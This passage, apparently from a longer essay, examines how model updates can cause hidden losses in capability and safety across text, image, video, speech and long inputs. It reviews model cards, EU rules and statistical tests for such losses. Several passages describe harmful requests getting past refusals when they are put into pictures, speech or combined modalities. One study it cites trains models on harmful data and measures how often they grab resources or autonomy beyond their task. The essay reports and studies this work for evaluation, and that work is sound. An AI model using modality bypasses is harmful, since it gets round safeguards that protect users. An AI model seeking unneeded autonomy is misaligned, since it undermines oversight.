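| Test | 3 Flash | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash | 3.7 Flash |
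|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv, without tools | 80.3 | 84.2 | 85.2 | 84.5 |
| MRCR, 128,000 tokens | 67.2 | 77.3 | 91.8 | 97.0 |
| MRCR, 1 million tokens | 22.1 | 26.6 | 54.0 | – |
| LVBench | – | – | 84.2 | 85.4 |

These results show no sign of a trade-off between long inputs and images. Gemini 3.7 Flash improved on long text and long video and scored slightly lower on charts, but the drop is less than half the standard error of the difference, assuming the chart test's usual 1,000 questions. The gains on long text are much larger than any change in the chart scores.

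The tables can show losses only on the tests they include. Google DeepMind included MMMU-Pro, a general test of image understanding, for Gemini 3.5 Flash but not for the next two models. It dropped the million-token test after 3.6 Flash and didn't include the video test until 3.7 Flash. A developer may have good reason to replace a test, for example if models have nearly mastered it. But outsiders can't see any loss on an omitted test or tell whether anyone measured it.

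### Inputs without a safety score

All the models in these tables accept audio and video as well as text and images, and the Gemini 3 models accept up to a million tokens, according to their model cards. None of the safety rows covers audio, video or long inputs.

Speech is the most obvious gap, because some companies sell models mainly for conversation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) describes a model for live voice and video. On Big Bench Audio, a test of reasoning about recordings, the model scored 95.9% at its highest thinking setting, compared with 90.7% for an earlier Gemini audio model. On a test of multi-step travel bookings, for which Google converted written requests to speech, it scored 90.8%, compared with 71.5% for the earlier model. The model card lists the content policies and the kinds of safety evaluation Google carried out, but gives no safety scores. Google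 could convert harmful requests to speech in the same way to test safety. Aloufi and colleagues did this with two other models and found that both were less safe with speech than with text.

The safety rows also lack sample sizes and error ranges, so it is hard to tell whether the changes of about a point that make up much of the text column are due to chance. The 12.9-point change could be due to chance only if the test were very small.

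The cards don't link any change to a stage of training. NVIDIA's developers tested their model after each stage, so they could see that most of its text losses came in one of them. The closest Google comes is the two columns for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which show that the violation rates rose further after the April preview but not what training took place in between. Some cards also compare a model with one it doesn't derive from. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, derives from Gemini 3 Pro, but its card compares it with Gemini 2.5 Flash. From 3.5 Flash onwards, each Flash model derives from the one it is compared with, so those comparisons come closer to measuring the effect of an update.

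Google probably knows more than it publishes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) mentions prompt sets for detecting noticeable regressions from the company's earlier image model.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers Google's newest large model, is much longer and divides safety differently, with separate chapters on misuse and loss of control. The misuse assessment covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and harmful manipulation, with outside testing in each area. The index in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the model's card to 13 October 2026.

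That arrangement suits its purpose of judging whether the model could contribute to severe harm, but it is less suited to finding a loss that affects only one input type. If a model refuses dangerous chemistry questions in text but answers some of them when they appear in a photo of a page, a single result for chemistry could hide the difference.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic call their equivalent documents system cards. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 has a separate table for requests that combine text with images, comparing the new models with earlier ones in each category of harm. The table reports the share of answers that were not unsafe, so higher is better, the reverse of Google's convention. It gives actual rates, not just changes, so readers can see how much room for improvement was left.

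Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmless response, alongside the figure for an earlier Claude model. It includes a margin of error for each rate, which Google's safety tables do not. Both companies' cards date from 2025, so they show that such reporting is practical, but they don't show what either company publishes now.

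### What developers have promised and what the law requires

In the United States, developers have published model cards largely under voluntary commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one. Critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Those commitments covered reporting a model's capabilities and limitations in general, but did not specifically mention losses between versions. Google published a card some weeks later, which a governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

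Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including evaluation results, and to give it to regulators on request. Annex XI requires developers, at a minimum, to state the modality and format of the model's inputs and outputs and to describe its design, training methods, data and computing resources. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, they must add a detailed account of their evaluations and adversarial testing.

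Annex XII lists the information developers must give companies that build products on their models. It again requires the modality and format of inputs and outputs and their maximum size, such as the context window length. Under the Act, this information should give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Developers of openly licensed models do not have to produce either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk.

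A developer could satisfy the requirement to list modalities by writing "text, images, audio and video". Neither annex requires a separate result for each modality or a comparison with the previous version. A company that builds on a model could argue that a large, known loss in the model's ability to read documents is a limitation it needed to know about, but the Act doesn't specify how large a loss would have to be to count.

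The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its transparency chapter includes a form on which developers mark the kinds of input and output a model handles. Signatories agree to update the form when the model changes and to keep old versions for ten years. A regulator could therefore compare versions, though the form doesn't cover the test results by modality that would reveal a loss.

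The Code's safety chapter comes closest to a rule about regressions. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. They must update the report if they have reason to think that a change has materially undermined their case that the risks are acceptable, and the Code lists further post-training as one way such a change can happen. Every signatory must assess four risks, which are loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Gemini 4 Argon report covers the same four.

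None of these rules requires a developer to disclose every regression. If weaker refusals with images made a model more useful to someone planning a chemical attack, the developer might have to update its report to the AI Office, although the public might see only a summary. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses were mostly in sexually suggestive and hateful content. A similar loss today would probably fall outside all four risks, and whether users heard about it would depend on what the developer chose to put in its model card.

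## How to test for losses across input types and report them

Many of the comparisons so far are open to doubt because they lack a score from before training, have too few questions or omit the input type most likely to show a loss. Published methods can fix most of these problems. The statistical tests are established practice, and the main one dates from 1947. Other methods, such as deliberately damaging a model to check a benchmark, come from a few recent studies, mostly of text models. The grid of input types that combines these methods and the report format below are proposals that still need to be tested on a real training sequence.

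### The test grid

The proposed grid has a row for each input regime and a column for each ability or safety behaviour. The table gives example tests for each row.

| Input regime | Ability tests | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | MMLU-Pro, IFEval, LiveCodeBench | Harmful requests in writing, and harmless ones that sound harmful |
| Long text | RULER, LongBench v2 | The same requests inside a long document |
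| One image | MMStar, OCRBench | The same requests shown in a picture |
| Several images | MuirBench, NLVR2 | The same requests divided among pictures |
| Video | Video-MME, MVBench | The same requests shown in a few frames |
| Speech | Big Bench Audio | The same requests read aloud |

The columns can follow a published example, *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), which combined 28 existing benchmarks to track text models through post-training. *CapTrack* separates what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default (such as refusing or writing at length) and how reliably it follows formats and instructions. One Qwen model with 80 billion weights, trained further on legal data, gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval but lost 16.4% on multilingual robustness. A developer who ran only the first two tests would have seen a slight improvement. *CapTrack* includes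 long text but no images, video or speech.

Developers should fill in the grid before training and after each stage. Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one shows which stage caused a loss, and comparing it with the starting model shows what loss remains after any repairs. Losses too small to notice at each stage can also add up. For example, five stages that each lower a score by 0.8 points lower it by 4 points in total. A stage can also be harmless alone but destructive after another, as Colasurdo and colleagues found.

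The scoring rules have to stay the same throughout. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text, and the model's reported accuracy on GSM8K went from 23.2% to 56.6%. Unreadable answers need a separate count. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), a study of legal questions, the smallest model gave unreadable answers to 19.1% of Bangla exam questions before fine-tuning and 0.8% afterwards. Better formatting could therefore account for part of any gain in its score.

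### Comparing answers to the same questions

Suppose the old and new versions of a model answer the same 2,000 questions. The new version gets 90 questions wrong that the old one got right and correctly answers 50 that the old one got wrong, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%.

If we treat the two accuracies as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points. The fall is then only about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. But the two versions did equally well on 1,860 of the questions, and those questions tell us nothing about which version is better. McNemar's test uses only the 140 that changed. If training had made no overall difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b losses and c gains,

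z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 40 / √140 ≈ 3.4

Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about once in a thousand tests. The same data that looked inconclusive now give strong evidence of a loss. A formula in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives the 95% interval for the change, where n is the number of questions:

(c − b)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

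Here that is −2.0 ± 1.2 points.

Miller recommended reporting paired differences for language models in 2024. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied a one-sided version of McNemar's test to compressed models, which store their weights less precisely. When they reran an unchanged Llama model with 8 billion weights, 1.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Switching hardware or software changed up to 2.8% of answers in the same way. The test flagged none of these harmless variations, but did flag a compressed version that had lost 0.8 points over 25,282 questions.

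Kübler and colleagues also report detecting a loss of 0.3 points, but this result is less convincing. They ran three tests and flagged a model if any p-value was below 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing had changed.) The lowest of the three was 0.025, which would no longer be below 0.05 after correcting for the number of tests.

Asking each question several times and averaging the results makes the estimate more precise. For HumanEval, which has 164 problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the paired standard error at about 4 points without averaging and 1 to 2 points with it.

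A model that misreads a picture may get every question about it wrong, so evaluators usually treat the picture, rather than the question, as the unit when calculating the standard error. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for such calculations, cites Miller's finding that standard errors can more than triple when they account for related answers. None of these methods measures random variation between training runs, so developers should repeat at least the cheaper stages with a second random seed.

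### Question-level forgetting

In the example, the net loss is 2% of the questions, but 7% of the results changed. The model went from correct to incorrect on 4.5% of all questions and from incorrect to correct on 2.5%. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) argues that these changes should not cancel, because remembering one president does not make up for forgetting another. The paper defines the 4.5% as forgetting. The 2.5% is backward transfer at the level of single questions.

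Singh found the same cancellation in 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median share of changed results was about five times the median net change. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

Some changes are only lucky guesses that came out differently. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options, and its accuracy is a, Harmon and colleagues estimate the forgetting due to chance as

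(1 − a_before)/(k − 1) · (1 − a_after)

With four options, the example gives 0.2/3 × 0.22, or about 1.5%, which leaves 3.0% as real forgetting. (Their own illustration, a fall from 80% to 70%, gives about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.)

The formula probably overstates how many changes are due to chance, because it assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. A model that always picks its most probable answer tends to repeat its guesses. For Kübler and colleagues' Llama model, which had an accuracy of 42%, the formula would predict that chance alone turns 3.7% of all results from right to wrong, even with ten options per question. In the rerun, only 1.3% of results changed in both directions combined. The comparison is rough, since some of those questions had no options. A rerun may also understate the effect of chance, because training can change a guess without changing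 the model's knowledge. Publishing the raw counts lets readers apply either correction.

Harmon and colleagues tested nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 text benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models generally forgot less. Instruction tuning caused the most forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge but improved mathematics, which a single average could hide. Reasoning training on small datasets changed little. Models trained heavily on code reasoning forgot more, but part of this apparent forgetting came from formatting errors, such as giving a number when the question asked for a letter.

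### How much there was to lose

A model that guesses on four-option questions scores 25%, so a fall from 60% to 55% uses up more of its real ability than it seems to. The share of questions that a model really knows, under the same assumption about guessing, is

(ka − 1)/(k − 1)

The correction gives 46.7% before and 40% after, so the model lost about 14% of its corrected score. On yes-or-no questions, the same five-point fall in raw accuracy would halve the corrected score, from 20% to 10%. Colasurdo and colleagues applied the correction to Janus-Pro, whose MMLU score fell from 49.2% to 32.3% as a result.

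The correction for guessing changes the apparent size of a loss but not the strength of the evidence for it, because it enlarges the standard error by the same factor. It also fails when a model stops guessing evenly. A model that has started answering yes to every question scores 50% on a balanced test, which the formula corrects to zero, as if the model had no ability on the task.

### Tolerance margins

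A difference may fail to reach statistical significance only because the test was small. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with a preset threshold for a negligible difference or with question-by-question results for the tasks it relied on.

An equivalence test is the established way to support such a claim. The developer declares a margin m and checks that the 90% interval for the change lies entirely between −m and +m. A developer concerned only about losses needs to check only that the lower end is above −m. In the example, the interval runs from −2.97 to −1.03 points. With a margin of 2 points, the result is undecided because the true loss could be more or less than 2 points. With a margin of 3 points, the new model just passes. The developer has to set the margin before seeing the data, because otherwise they could choose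 3 points to get a pass.

Small margins need many questions. If d is the share of results that change, then for an 80% chance of passing when there is no true difference, a test needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · d / m²

If 7% of results change, the test requires about 1,080 questions for a margin of 2 points and 4,330 for a margin of 1. For compressed models and a 2-point margin, Singh gives 2,164 questions for MMLU and 749 for GPQA. The widely used Diamond version of GPQA has 198 questions. Post-training probably changes more answers than compression does, which would raise the number of questions required.

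No formula can set the margin, because it depends on how much a loss would harm users. Thede and colleagues call a relative loss of 1% to 5% minor and one above 20% catastrophic, but these labels can mislead when applied to safety. If a model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 98% to 94%, the loss would count as minor, even though the rate of unsafe responses would triple. It would make sense to set tighter margins for refusals than for general knowledge, and a separate margin for the whole training sequence.

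### False alarms across many cells

A grid like this easily reaches 40 cells. Even if training changed nothing, 40 tests at the 5% level would give about two false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, there would be at least one false alarm 87% of the time. Kaplan (2026) checked this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* by having 40 model versions answer the same questions twice. On one measure, the two samples differed significantly for 2 of the 40 versions.

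Holm's correction is a standard remedy. It compares the smallest of 40 p-values with 0.05/40, or 0.00125, the next smallest with 0.05/39, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The 90-to-50 result has a p-value of about 0.001 and would pass if it were the smallest. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) applies this correction to 40 paired tests and marks the 28 that its authors planned before collecting the main data.

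Stricter thresholds also miss more real losses, and for safety a miss may be worse than a false alarm. As a compromise, developers could name the most important cells in advance, apply Holm's correction to those, and use the rest as a screen. They would then retest any flagged cell on new questions. If nothing had changed, about two of 40 cells would be flagged the first time, but on average only 0.1 would be flagged again.

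Pooling all the cells into one test avoids the problem but can hide a loss confined to one kind of input. Kübler and colleagues therefore also compare the largest single drop with the largest drop in simulated coin tosses. For one compressed Llama model, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21 and the largest-drop test gave 0.014.

### Checking that a test can detect damage

An unchanged score is reassuring only if the test would have detected a loss. Kaplan checked this by damaging models on purpose, training each version of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers and varying the share that was subtly harmful. Kaplan then measured how often each version turned down chances to gain resources or autonomy that its task did not require. The table shows the change in this rate, in percentage points, from a version trained only on correct answers.

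| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reasons before answering | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning switched off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −42.9 |

Comparing the fine-tuned model with one trained on correct answers separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning in general. The results also show why it is useful to test with reasoning both on and off. When 75% of the training data was harmful, a developer who tested only with reasoning on would have found nothing wrong, although the same weights behaved very differently with reasoning off.

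Kaplan also reports the smallest change that each test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. This was about 3 points for this measure with reasoning on, but 11 to 23 points for a set of 35 harmful requests, so a test of that size could miss a serious loss of refusals. The study covers only two small models, on text alone, and Kaplan acknowledges not fixing the reference margin of ±5 points before measuring.

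Developers could check tests for other inputs in a similar way. For a document-reading test, they could lower the resolution of the pages in steps and see when the score starts to fall. For image tests, they could train copies of the model on increasing amounts of video without any still images and see which scores change. At least one test in each row should require the model to write freely, since Janus-Pro kept its multiple-choice scores after losing the ability to continue an English sentence.

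### The same content in every form

Scores for text and images are hard to compare when the questions differ. Matched inputs can isolate one difference at a time. In one test of abilities, researchers repeated a single picture to imitate the length of a video. *CSR-Bench* (2026) uses matched inputs to test safety. It has a model rewrite each picture and question as one sentence, then compares the scores for the two forms.

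Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, put each of 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, including writing, pictures, video, speech and combinations. They used text and speech recognition to check the wording in the pictures containing text and in the recordings. They also asked each model a harmless question about the input, and counted a response only if the model had understood the input. The table gives the percentage of those responses that were harmful.

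| Model | One modality | Two modalities | Three modalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3 | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9 | 20.5 | 28.8 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1 | 36.8 | 36.6 |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3 | 57.8 | 64.9 |

Gemini 3 Flash looks safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro with one modality at a time, but it is clearly less safe with two or three together. Pan and colleagues also score each model's consistency across the 24 forms. Unified-IO 2 scored highest of the 11 models they tested because it was unsafe on nearly all the forms, so a consistency score is useful only alongside the safety rates themselves.

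These figures compare finished models. To find out whether a training stage harmed safety more with images than with text, a developer would need the change in the gap:

(unsafe rate with images, after − before) − (unsafe rate with text, after − before)

In tests by Lou and colleagues, R1-Onevision was less safe with images than with captions, but its reasoning training had narrowed the gap by 3.7 points. The training raised the unsafe rate on MM-SafetyBench by 13.1 points with images and 16.8 points with captions.

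A before-and-after comparison should also use only the requests that both versions understood, and report how many there were. Otherwise a model that became worse at understanding speech could seem safer or less safe just because the set of requests had changed. The 24 forms include no long documents or sets of images, so developers would have to build those.

### Lost or only hidden

A low score does not show whether a model has lost an ability or stopped using it. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. The researchers thought this was too fast for the knowledge to have disappeared, and when they briefly retrained the model to test for recovery, the results supported that view.

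A score from the middle of a training stage can make the damage look worse than it will be at the end, because some forgetting can partly reverse. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues taught a small model facts about invented people, then trained it only on new facts. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly returned as the same training continued, and then slowly declined. Early in training, the internal representations of all the old facts had moved in the same direction, towards the answers that were common in the new data. Subtracting this shared movement removed the collapse, which occurred only when the new answers came from a limited part of the vocabulary. This fits the finding by Zhu and colleagues that a model trained to count became more likely to use number words when captioning ordinary pictures. *Two Timescales of Forgetting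 in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes a fast change in outputs from a slow loss of the underlying representation.

The easiest way to check whether a model has lost an ability is to state the required format in the prompt and include a few worked examples. If accuracy returns, the ability was still there. If not, the next check is to retrain the model briefly on some old examples and test it on others. This works well for unrelated facts, because learning some of them doesn't teach the model the rest. For a skill such as reading charts, though, retraining may just teach the skill again. A fairer test would be to retrain a model that never had the skill in the same way and compare how fast the two improve. Even if neither check restores the ability, the model may still have it in a form that these methods don't reach.

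Users lose an ability whether post-training hides it or erases it, so developers should report the loss and then use the diagnosis to choose a repair. A short repair stage may be enough for a hidden ability, while an erased one may need much more of the original data. For dangerous knowledge, hiding is worse than erasing, because another prompt may bring back what safety training has only hidden.

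### A short report format

Singh proposes that developers state a margin, run the paired test, report the share of changed results, compare the number of questions with the number required, and release the results for each question. The format below extends this list to models with several kinds of input. Its entries are invented and use the example of 2,000 questions.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
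| Baseline checkpoint | The model just before this stage. A second table compares the new model with the last public release. |
| Stage | Supervised fine-tuning on video |
| Regimes tested | Short text, one image, several images and video, with reasoning on and off |
| Regimes not tested | Speech, and text longer than 32,000 tokens |
| Change with interval | Reading documents from one image: 80.0% to 78.0%, a change of −2.0 points (95% interval −3.2 to −0.8), with 90 questions lost and 50 gained. The margin set in advance was 2 points. |
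| Losses accepted, and why | This loss may exceed the margin. Adding still images to the training data removed it but cost 4 points on video, so the developer accepted it for this release. |

Without the list of untested regimes, readers may take a missing result as good news. A developer may reasonably accept a loss in one ability for a larger gain in another, and the last field lets users judge whether that choice suits them. For safety tests, the entry should give the change in the unsafe response rate as well as the rates before and after training, which Google's model cards leave out.

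### Cost, leakage and secrecy

Forty cells of 2,000 questions each would require 80,000 answers for every checkpoint, and video and long documents take a lot of compute to process. CapTrack uses subsets of large benchmarks to keep its total to about 19,300 examples. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model on MMLU-Pro ten times with some randomness and dropped the questions whose results stayed the same, which cut the test from 12,032 questions to 6,807. The shorter test kept 86% of the changed results for one compressed model and 89% for another.

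That method suits small changes, but it could hide large ones. It removes the questions that a model always answers correctly, which are the ones a collapse like Nemotron's on RULER would affect. Keeping a random sample of those questions would guard against this. Developers could also run a small version of the grid after each stage and the full version only at the start and end. Calculating the statistics takes almost no compute.

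Developers can publish detailed results while keeping the test questions private. If the questions leaked into later training data, they would raise scores and might conceal real losses. McNemar's test needs only the counts of questions lost and gained, so developers could publish those, or a list of right and wrong results under anonymous question numbers. When they replace an old test set, they should run both the old and new models on the replacement so that the comparison remains valid.

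Companies may also worry that results for each stage would reveal how they train their models. A public report could use broad labels such as "fine-tuning" and "reinforcement learning", or cover only the change between releases, while regulators or outside auditors see the full grid. Attackers could also learn from a published weakness which kind of input to use. This concern is harder to answer, but a developer could fix a serious weakness before publishing the details, or publish the rates without the prompts. These suggestions are untested, and a trial would have to show whether the reports stay useful once companies have removed what they consider sensitive.
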